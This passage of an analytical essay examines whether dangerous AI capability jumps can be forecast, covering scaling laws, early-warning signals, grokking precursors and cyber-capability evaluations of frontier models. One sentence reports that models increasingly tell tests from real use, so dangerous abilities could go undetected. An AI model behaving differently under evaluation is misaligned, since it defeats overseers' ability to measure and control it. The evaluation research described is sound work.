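*L*∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even in an infinitely large model. The required model size is very sensitive to *L*∞. With an exponent of 0.2, for example, halving the estimated gap between η and *L*∞ multiplies that size by 32.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* how uncertain that gap can be. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully extrapolated the loss to one with 268 million. This extrapolation, to about 60 times the compute, reaches further than any properly tested capability forecast from small models. But it worked well only after they had tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With four combinations, they could see no scaling law. When they repeated the fit with independent samples of training runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further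 out, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied so much.

A loss threshold is also of little use for predicting the first jump of its kind, because η is unknown until someone sees a model cross it. After that, it can help predict which other models trained on the same data will have the ability. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that models with equal loss have similar capabilities across different sizes, designs and training settings, but they warn that changing the training data breaks this link. Snell and colleagues found an example in two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. Even with loss measured on the same separate text, the second version began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first.

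*Phase-Transitional Scaling* (2025) uses information from other tasks instead. It fits S-curves to 12 capabilities and reports that the complexity of the data accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in their thresholds. If that relation held for new tasks, it would give an estimate of the curve's midpoint, which the flat part alone cannot. On data outside the fit, its forecasts were also four times as accurate as those from power laws. This is weaker support than it sounds, because an S-curve has an obvious advantage over a power law if the fit includes models already past the threshold. Wu and Lo point out that earlier S-curve forecasts usually included such models.

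### How often scaling trends fail

All these methods assume that performance follows some regular trend. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found such a trend for the average score over many tasks but left predicting individual tasks to future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined that study's 46 tasks individually. Only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, was very noisy or showed no trend.

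A regular trend in one study could also disappear in another. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean scaling law in a second set of experiments, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Performance on BoolQ's true or false questions showed no trend in the second set, apparently because the models in that set covered too narrow a range of losses. The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

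The average hides these failures, so it is of little use to someone worried about one dangerous ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better methods may eventually make individual tasks more predictable. For now, they advise researchers to check that a scaling law holds in their own setting before relying on it. But before a jump happens, forecasters can check only the part of the curve below it.

Even a correct trend across model sizes would not give the exact time of a jump in a particular model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that Pythia models acquired the same ability at different points in training depending on the seed, though larger models did so earlier on average. Predicting jumps within a single training run is easier and has had more success. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted the timing of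 jumps in individual runs of small models, using a known internal change that comes first. This gives warning during a run, whereas extrapolation across sizes is meant to give it before the run begins.

### When developers change how they train models

Forecasts from past models also assume that future models will be made in much the same way. That assumption failed in early 2025, when many developers released reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) measured how this change affected one method of estimating capabilities.

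The researchers gave a language model pairs of transcripts in which two other models had solved the same easy problems, and asked it to judge which was more capable from how they had solved them. They then converted these judgments into an estimate of how each new model would do on harder problems, calibrating the conversion on models from the previous six months. For models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the method's mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline of assuming that every new model was as capable as the average earlier one.

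For models released in early 2025, the error in mathematics was 0.24 for three models of the older kind and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge underestimated all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale. On the simplest scale of this type, 2.5 units is the difference between solving half of a set of equally hard problems and 92 per cent of them. When the researchers removed the written reasoning from the transcripts, the error fell to 3.37, still far higher than for the older kind of model.

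The judge's estimates failed when the relation between how a model works through easy problems and what it can do on hard ones had changed. The size of the improvement does not seem to have been the main problem. In the later periods, the estimates were no worse for models far above the previous best than for those close to it, although by then the models used for calibration included reasoning models. The judge at least had access to the new models' answers. A forecaster extrapolating from the scores of late-2024 models would have had even less evidence.

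Changes of this kind may become more common. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, and from letting it use more computing power when it answers. Two models with the same pretraining compute or the same loss can then differ greatly in what they can do, so neither quantity determines where a jump will occur. Bengio and colleagues say the pace of future improvement is hard to predict, and that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

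## Signs that appear before a jump

Forecasters can extrapolate little from a score that stays flat until a jump, but other measurements may change earlier. Some physical systems and ecosystems behave differently as they approach a transition, so observers can sometimes tell that one is coming without knowing at what point it will occur.

### Slower recovery near a transition

Critical slowing down means that a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches certain transitions. For example, as a bowl gradually flattens, a marble inside it takes longer to return to the middle after a nudge, and repeated random nudges carry it further away. The variance of the marble's position therefore rises. Its autocorrelation also rises, meaning that each position becomes more like the one shortly before it.

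In a standard model, a stable state disappears when the control parameter reaches a critical value. If *d* is the distance to that value, the state *x* changes at the rate *d* − *x*², plus random noise. Without noise, *x* settles at √*d*, and after a small disturbance its deviation from √*d* shrinks as e^(−2√*d* *t*), where *t* is time. With noise, the variance of *x* is proportional to 1/√*d*.

| Distance to the transition | Time for a disturbance to shrink by 63% | Variance, relative to the start | Correlation between values one time unit apart |
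|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 10 | 0.82 |

Three quarters of the way to the transition, the variance has only doubled. Most of the increase comes near the end.

The way variance rises can also suggest where the transition lies. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, fits the variance with a curve that goes to infinity at an unknown value of the control parameter. The method raises an alarm if this curve fits much better than a straight line three times in a row. In 100 simulations of a system with a transition at about 3.08, the alarm always came before the transition. In one run, it came at 2.70 and the estimated transition was 3.19. The earliest alarms, those before 2.4, gave the least accurate estimates, which were far too low. Masuda also shows that rising variance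 alone is weak evidence of a coming transition, because increasing noise also produces it when no transition is ahead.

The absence of a signal doesn't rule out a transition either. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that unrelated fluctuations can hide the signal until very late. Suppose an observer of the system in the table raises the alarm when the variance is 50 per cent above its starting level. If the measurement contains no unrelated fluctuations, 44 per cent of the original distance is left when the alarm comes. If they make up nine tenths of the initial variance, less than 3 per cent is left.

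Which part of a system people watch matters a great deal. *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations* (Kato and Masuda, 2026) simulates networks of oscillators that start to move in step. On some measures, watching four well-chosen oscillators out of 100 worked almost as well as watching all of them. But the researchers had to observe the whole network first to choose those four, and the choice worked best when they did this close to the transition.

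### Water that does not boil at its boiling point

A first-order transition may give no such warning, because the old phase can remain stable after the critical point. Liquid water at 100 °C still recovers from small disturbances. To boil, it needs a bubble large enough to grow, and surface tension crushes the small ones. The energy needed to form a bubble of the critical size is

*W* = 16πσ³/(3Δ*p*²),

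where σ is the surface tension and Δ*p* is the difference between the pressure inside the bubble and the pressure of the liquid. Random molecular motion supplies this energy at a rate proportional to e^(−*W*/*kT*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. Heating the water lowers *W*, and because *W* is in the exponent, a small change can have an enormous effect. Avedisian (1985), in *The Homogeneous Nucleation Limits of Liquids*, calculated how long one would have to wait for such a bubble in a cubic centimetre of water at atmospheric pressure, away from any solid surface:

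| Temperature | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 287 °C | About 10⁶⁸ years |
| 297 °C | 370 billion years |
| 302 °C | 3 minutes |
| 307 °C | 0.2 billionths of a second |

The highest temperature experimenters have reached with liquid water at this pressure is also about 302 °C. Bubbles form much more easily in a normal pan, often from gas at the surface of the metal. According to *Surface Engineering for Phase Change Heat Transfer* (2014), boiling on ordinary surfaces typically begins 6 to 10 °C above the boiling point. In *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, Chang (2007) rejects the idea that pure water always boils at 100 °C under normal pressure. Around 1800, scientists were already reporting that water could reach 112 °C once they had removed the dissolved air.

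The boiling point is the lowest temperature at which bubbles of steam can grow, but when boiling actually starts also depends on the container, dissolved gas and chance. In a kettle that warms by 10 °C a minute, water that boils 6 to 10 °C above the boiling point does so up to a minute late. For pure water that touches no solid surface, the delay would be about 20 minutes. Similarly, a forecaster who knew the critical point of a first-order capability jump would know when the jump becomes possible, but not exactly when it would happen.

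Something similar can happen in a neural network. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) trained small networks with 170 weights to learn two features of the data. From random starting weights, a network learned both within about 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then started a network in a state where it had learned only the stronger feature. Learning both would have lowered the loss, but every small change to the weights raised it. The network stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the second feature.

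Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, and this randomness eventually pushed the network over the barrier. As in the theory of bubbles, the average wait depended exponentially on the amount of noise. Its logarithm rose linearly with the inverse of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If the barrier makes the wait 100 times longer at one learning rate, it makes the wait 10,000 times longer at half that rate.

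If the chance of escape is the same in every epoch and the average wait is 5,500 epochs, one run in ten will escape within about 580 epochs and another one in ten will need more than 12,700. How long a run has already waited doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. Ersoy and Wiesner trapped their networks deliberately, so their experiment shows that such delays are possible, but not that they cause grokking in ordinary training.

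### Warnings in lakes and beehives

Ecologists have tested early-warning signals for much longer than AI researchers have. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes some successes. In Wisconsin, Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish in a lake, and the variance and autocorrelation of their measurements rose as the ecosystem approached a lasting change. Sediments from another lake show that it switched back and forth between clear and murky for years before it became permanently murky.

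A transition followed in both cases, but a fair test also needs records in which none did. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested indicators on plankton records from nine lakes, divided into 44 series that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance. The best group of methods, which combined several kinds of plankton, was right about 71 per cent of the time on yearly data, with an uncertainty range of 47 to 87 per cent.

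A machine-learning detector recognised 92 per cent of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it raised false alarms in 80 per cent of the series without one. In a collection with the same mix of series, only about 17 per cent of its alarms would be right. A lake manager would learn almost nothing from an alarm, because 15 per cent of all the series led to a transition. When the researchers scaled the data differently, the detector gave far fewer false alarms but missed 88 per cent of the transitions.

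One reason for the poor results is that many of the abrupt changes were not the type of transition for which the theory predicts these signals. O'Brien and colleagues examined 18 records of total plant and animal plankton in the lakes and found only four that fit that type. The others included sudden shifts that may have followed sudden changes in the environment. People who monitor neural networks face the same difficulty as long as nobody knows which capability jumps are phase transitions.

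*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more recent negative result, based on temperatures from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with mites and collapsed, while five treated ones survived. Suppose someone picks one hive from each group and uses an indicator to predict which will collapse. On daily data, rising autocorrelation would give the right answer in 48 per cent of such pairs and rising variance in 32 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A fall in average temperature did best, at 66 per cent on more detailed data, though ten hives are too few for a precise figure.

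Models of bee colonies have a transition with critical slowing down, which gave some reason to hope for a warning signal. But a year of data from a simulated colony showed no lasting, statistically significant signal. With records of 10,000 days, a signal emerged only after about 1,600 days, which is far too slow to be useful to a beekeeper. In real colonies, temperature is also an imperfect measure of a colony's strength, and the bees' death rate can change too fast for the slowing to become visible.

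### Progress that scores do not show

Developers have much better data than beekeepers. They can record every weight in a network throughout training and look for the parts an ability depends on.

Grokking provides the clearest example. Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had learned addition on a clock with 113 numbers. They found that it represented the numbers as angles and combined them with identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, which let them measure how much of this mechanism was already present in earlier copies of the network. The mechanism had grown steadily while the score on unseen sums stayed flat, and the score jumped when the network got rid of its memorised answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats grokking as the delayed effect of a hidden mechanism. The boiling of very pure water is different, because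 nothing accumulates before the decisive bubble forms.

Researchers have to know the mechanism to measure progress this way, and in this case they found it in a fully trained network. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tests a measure that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. The measure compares the result of training on batch A and then batch B with the result of the reverse order. The difference shows how strongly the loss surface curves around the network's current weights.

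Xu trained one set of transformers to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and another to track how deeply brackets were nested. The measure rose sharply before grokking in all 15 bracket runs that grokked, and in all 11 command runs where Xu could detect a rise. One other command run grokked without a usable warning. Changes to training that increased the measure also made grokking happen sooner, which suggests that the link between the two is not a coincidence.

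This sign is less useful for dating the jump. In slow runs, the rise came when the network was 3 to 10 per cent of the way to grokking, so the jump could come 10 to 33 times as far into training as the sign. Xu fitted a formula to the warning times in the command runs, but for runs longer than about 39,000 steps it puts the warning before the start of training. False alarms are also a problem. An earlier study of arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), reports that in hindsight such geometric measures separated the operations a network grokked from the rest, but they could not be used to predict which ones it would grok.

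Other measures change too late to give a warning. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) tracks how far disturbances spread through the updates to a network's weights, and finds that this spread starts to grow differently with network size at the time of the jump. That change may help explain the jump, but Wang does not test whether it can predict one.

A precursor is a measurable change inside a model that comes before a capability jump. The best-known one in language models is the formation of an attention head that looks at the previous token. Induction heads depend on this previous-token head. To continue the text "A B C A", an induction head has to find the token that followed the first A. It can do so because the previous-token head, which must be in an earlier layer, has already attached to B the information that A came just before it. *A Review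 of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that previous-token heads develop first, and that all the models with more than one layer in the 2022 study of 34 transformers went through the abrupt change.

Howe looked for the same order in published training checkpoints of language models. In Pythia models at about 1.1 billion tokens, a score for attention to the previous token had risen to 0.37, roughly ten times its starting level, but repetition in the text barely improved the models' predictions. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, they could copy well. The precursor also appeared before copying in two generations of OLMo models. The checkpoints are too far apart to time the jump precisely, and each configuration has only one training run.

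### Forecasts for individual training runs

To test real forecasts, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. They learned an artificial language in which passages sometimes repeated at varying distances, so an induction head was useful. Howe counted the jump once repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 on two successive tests. A drop of 2 means the model gives the right token about seven times as much probability.

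The 30 models made the jump between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An existing formula that relates the formation of induction heads to settings such as batch size predicts the same step for all of them, because their settings were identical. The appearance of the previous-token head was a much better predictor. The models developed this head in almost the same order as they made the jump, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). It appeared a median of 975 steps before the jump, or about 15 per cent of the training time up to the jump.

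The loss curve gave an equally accurate ranking, with a correlation of 0.977, when Howe chose the best loss threshold in hindsight. But the loss crossed that threshold only 50 steps before the jump in the median run, and in at least one run it crossed 25 steps after the jump. A high correlation can therefore come from detecting a jump that is already under way. The early, gradual improvement in copying was even less useful, because its timing was almost unrelated to the timing of the jump.

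Howe used 15 of the models to set a forecast range of 825 to 1,125 steps after the sign. The other 15 all jumped within that range. It is 300 steps wide, while the jumps were spread over 1,750 steps, so the sign removed most of the uncertainty about when each model would jump. Howe then fixed the rule in a public record before testing it on new configurations. It did well in both tests, but a further experiment showed that this was partly luck. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between sign and jump 2.3 times as long.

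A rule based on proportions worked better. Across 80 runs, the sign appeared at a median of 84.3% of the way to the jump, and always between 74% and 90%. The jump should therefore come at about 1.19 times the step at which the sign appears. Howe set the predicted range at 1.11 to 1.36 times that step and tested it on models trained with a new learning rate.

| Test | What was new | Rule | Jumps within the predicted range | False alarms |
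|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining models | Random seed | Fixed gap | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | Fixed gap | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | Different language | Fixed gap | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test | Learning rate | Proportion | 5 of 5 | None |

The last test is encouraging but small. A rule that was right only 55 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of getting all five right. The predicted range is also fairly wide. If the sign appears at step 10,000, the best estimate for the jump is step 11,900, but it could come anywhere from step 11,100 to step 13,600. Howe doesn't know why the proportion is about 0.84, or whether it would be the same for other abilities.

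### When the sign appears without the ability

The false-alarm figures come from models that Howe prevented from developing induction heads. Howe trained some on text without repetition and gave others only one layer. In the first group, the previous-token head never formed, which surprised Howe. It didn't form because each token in the artificial language depended only on the one before it, so a model could predict the next token from the current one. Looking further back helped only when a passage repeated.

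Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the next token depended on both the current token and the previous one, which made attention to the previous token useful even without repetition. The sign appeared between steps 650 and 4,400 in all 10 models that could never develop induction heads, so relying on it would have produced ten false predictions of a jump.

The repaired alarm required both the previous-token head and the first gradual improvement in copying to be present at the same test. Neither signal was reliable alone, since the improvement in copying also gave brief false alarms in 2 of the 10 models that later made the jump. The combination, which Howe had fixed in advance, gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked models. In the 10 models that made the jump, it predicted the order of the jumps perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

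In all, the appropriate signal gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent. These results concern a single ability in small models, which Howe trained on artificial languages with one consumer graphics card. Most importantly, researchers had known since 2022 that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so Howe knew what to look for.

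### When nobody knows the precursor

An alternative is to use a general measure that needs no knowledge of the mechanism. Howe tried this on grokking. One measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but raised false alarms in new runs that could not generalise. It had mostly been detecting changes Howe had made to the training process. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning on image classifiers, but failed when Howe changed how they were trained. A developer who adopts a new training method could therefore lose the warning when it is most needed.

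To find a precursor of a specific ability, such as writing exploits, a laboratory would first need models that had acquired the ability, with copies saved at short intervals during training. Researchers could work out which parts of the finished model the ability depends on, then go back through the copies to see which of those parts formed first. They would also have to find out whether the ability can develop without these early parts, for example by preventing them from forming in a small model. If it can, a model that lacks them may still acquire the ability.

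The laboratory would then need many runs to measure how long the gap is and how often the sign is misleading. Howe recommends building a library of models that cannot acquire the ability, either because the relevant training text is missing or because their design rules it out. Some should be designed to trigger false alarms by making the precursor useful for another reason. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 such runs with no false alarms. Developers typically train a frontier model only once, so nearly all of these runs would have to use smaller models. Researchers would also have to repeat the checks whenever a change in training might alter the timing.

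Researchers can use smaller models to find signs that precede a jump only if those models can acquire the ability. If the ability first appears in the largest model ever trained, researchers could monitor only the components they think the task requires. They would not know which component forms last, or how long before the jump it forms.

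## Whether a critical point would mark the start of danger

Even if a laboratory found the component that an ability depends on and knew exactly when it would form, it might not know when the model would become dangerous. The argument's third premise is that crossing this critical point is what makes a model dangerous, but the point concerns only a structure that the model learns. Danger depends on what people, or the model acting by itself, can do with the whole system, including the tools connected to the model, the computing power available for each task and the defences of the targets.

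The learning threshold is the amount of training at which the structure forms. The danger threshold is the amount of training at which someone could first use the model to do serious harm. Better tools lower the danger threshold and better defences raise it, but neither changes the learning threshold.

### Abrupt and gradual harm

Capability and harm can each rise abruptly or gradually:

| | Harm rises abruptly | Harm rises gradually |
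|---|---|---|
| **Capability rises abruptly** | A developer gives everyone access to a model that is suddenly much better at writing exploits | The developer gives the same model only to selected defenders, and attackers catch up later |
| **Capability rises gradually** | Each step of a long task becomes a little more reliable, until the whole task suddenly becomes feasible | Text generators improve year by year, and criminals use them for more and more scams |

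The top row describes one model under two release policies. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI concludes that wide access would probably have forced software makers to patch flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Under restricted access, software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in late September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

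The scam example is partly an assumption. Bengio and colleagues write that criminals' use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on how common it is remain limited.

Harm can also rise without any new frontier capability. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed this largely to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not observed a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws companies were finding.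 The increase had probably been under way for weeks before anyone recognised it.

### A task of fifty steps

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Average number of attempts per success |
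|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.92 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 0.94 | 4.5% | 22 |
| 0.96 | 13% | 7.7 |
| 0.98 | 36% | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 |

When reliability per step rises by a tenth, the success rate rises 117-fold. This success rate is an all-or-nothing score, but here the score is not an artefact, because an intruder who completes 45 of the 50 steps may gain nothing. CSET similarly defends such scores by arguing that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all. The jump in this example doesn't require a new structure to form, so a forecaster who looked for a critical point might not find one.

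Where the danger starts also depends on the attacker. An attacker who could make 100 attempts unnoticed would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one success even at a reliability of 0.90 per step. If the model can detect a failed step and retry it once, with an independent 90 per cent chance of success, its reliability per step rises to 0.99. Software that lets a model check and repeat its work could therefore move it from the top row of the table to the bottom one without further training.

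A test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) closely resembles this example. The institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts.

The steps are probably not equally hard. If they were, and the first failure ended an attempt, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of ten, though that could be chance. But if one or two hard steps hold models back, there could be a real threshold in learning those steps, and the average number of steps would not reveal it.

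The simulated network also had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, where the danger threshold would be higher.

### Jump or trend in cyber capability

Cyber capability is the best available test of the premise, because several organisations have measured it repeatedly. Whether it jumped in the spring of 2026 depends on the measure:

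| Measure | Comparison | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Success on expert-level security tasks | GPT-5.4: 52.4% | 68.6% |
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.6: 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Known browser flaws turned into full exploits | Other models in the same set-up: 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

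The first row gives AISI's figures, as reported by The Decoder, a technology news site. The last row's figures come from Anthropic, which calls one stage of the exploit test a "capability cliff". In its published description of the model, Anthropic also wrote of "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many tests. The graded measures rose by about a third, while those that require complete success rose from zero.

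Growth over several years looks more like a trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at just over 10 per cent in early 2024 and 50 per cent by late 2025. For harder tasks, researchers use the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time human experts need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon at 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months.

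Others found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months in offensive cyber capabilities for models released since 2024. AISI used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to derive a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

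AISI's two estimates lead to very different forecasts. The institute put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. Reaching 16 hours would take about six doublings, or almost four years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts their results among the largest jumps since the institute began testing. But AISI could not tell whether the results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend, partly because the tests had become too easy. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them. The Decoder reports that METR's measurements at this level were also not robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

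On an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber tests, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. An earlier analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, pooled several tests and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead. Epoch AI attributes the early scepticism about Mythos Preview to tests of a weaker, earlier version of the model and to tests on which the best models already had nearly full marks. Its own estimate is therefore the better one, though the confidence interval is wide.

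The index mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws. It is unclear whether their ability to find new ones jumped. In May 2026 the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. However, Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, a code library that people had already checked heavily with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

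Another step came in the autumn on Zero Energy, a simulated network that AISI had spent five months building, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that there were 23 such runs. The British agency NCSC published its view the same day under the title *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

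AISI was better placed than almost anyone to foresee these steps, but the spring models advanced faster than its trend. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute had never presented its curve as a forecast, and says that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. CSET had raised the possibility of such a jump but gave no date. It also describes forecasting competitions in which researchers greatly underestimated one year's test scores and did much better the next year.

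These trends plot skill against release date rather than training compute, data or steps, so they cannot show whether any model crossed a critical point.

### Abilities that testers find later

A model's measured ability also depends on how hard the testers try to bring it out. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 50 per cent reliability with a budget of two million tokens per task. When the researchers reran the failed tasks with ten million tokens each, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. That gain is equivalent to ten months of progress at one doubling every 5.7 months, though some of it may come from having a second try.

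Suppose serious danger began at a horizon of eight hours. A developer who had tested only with the smaller budget would expect to reach that level in almost eight months, even though the same model would already be past it with the larger budget.

AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over the years, and it says models can do more than these tests show. It allows 100 million tokens in the simulated attacks and expects performance to keep improving beyond that. The software around a model also affects what it can do. In the browser test, one other model managed two of the 41 exploits, but only with a proprietary program directing its work.

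Developers also keep training a model after the first tests. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that a notable capability jump does not always require a new model release.

Tests can miss an ability for other reasons. CSET points out that tests can generally show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Tests also take time to prepare. Almost a year passed after GPT-4's release before researchers had designed and run trials of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. The trials found no clear benefit. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

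Access can also change later. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Users can often remove an open model's safeguards, and no one can withdraw the model. Running one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model somewhat less capable at this task. An ability limited to a few approved customers may therefore become cheap and widely available within months, long after the model that first had it crossed any learning threshold.

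### A structure shared by many dangerous tasks

A defender of the argument could accept all this and reply that many dangerous tasks may depend on the same learned structure, perhaps a general way of noticing and correcting mistakes. Finding the threshold for that structure would then be useful even if danger began somewhat later. Mythos Preview offers some support for this reply. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its security skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The similar doubling times for cyber and software tasks also fit a shared cause, though that cause could simply be more compute.

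Other results make it less likely that a single structure controls all these skills. If one did, the skills should rise more or less together. But Mythos Preview was far ahead at writing exploits and not clearly ahead at finding flaws. The open model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the long simulated attack. However, AISI has only a few simulated attacks and treats the comparison based on them as the weaker evidence.

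Researchers would need to experiment on the inside of models to show that a shared structure exists. Barez and colleagues distinguish evidence that a mechanism is necessary for a behaviour from evidence that it is sufficient. To test necessity, researchers could disable the suspected structure and see whether the model then fails at several dangerous tasks but keeps its unrelated abilities. To test sufficiency, they could transfer the structure to a model that lacks it and see whether that model can then do the tasks.

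Researchers would also want to change the training data so that the structure forms later, and check that this delays all the tasks. Even if the tasks draw on the same knowledge, they might not all be delayed, as the unscrambling task in Lubana and colleagues' artificial language showed.

If the structure and the tools people already have were enough for a model to do the dangerous tasks, danger would begin no later than when the structure formed. If the structure were necessary for those tasks, its absence would show that a model could not yet do them, which ordinary tests cannot show. This would hold only while no outside tool could replace the structure. Larger models might also do the tasks by a different mechanism, as Hu and colleagues suspect happened in some of their experiments.

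## One jump measured in compute, data and training steps

A learning threshold is an amount of training, which developers can measure in arithmetic operations, tokens of text or updates to the weights. As long as the model and training method stay the same, the three counts rise together, and any of them can mark when a jump happens. If the developer changes either, the jump may come earlier by one count and later by another. A threshold measured on one model in a single unit can therefore be badly wrong for another model.

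### A threshold as a surface

A capability's threshold usually depends on more than two quantities, including model size, the amount and content of the training text, the learning rate and the amount of text in each training step. The combinations at which the capability appears form a surface in a space with one dimension for each quantity, whereas water's boiling points form a line on a chart of temperature and pressure. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) notes that studies of emergence in other complex systems often follow a system through time, while research on large AI models mainly uses model size, data size and training steps.

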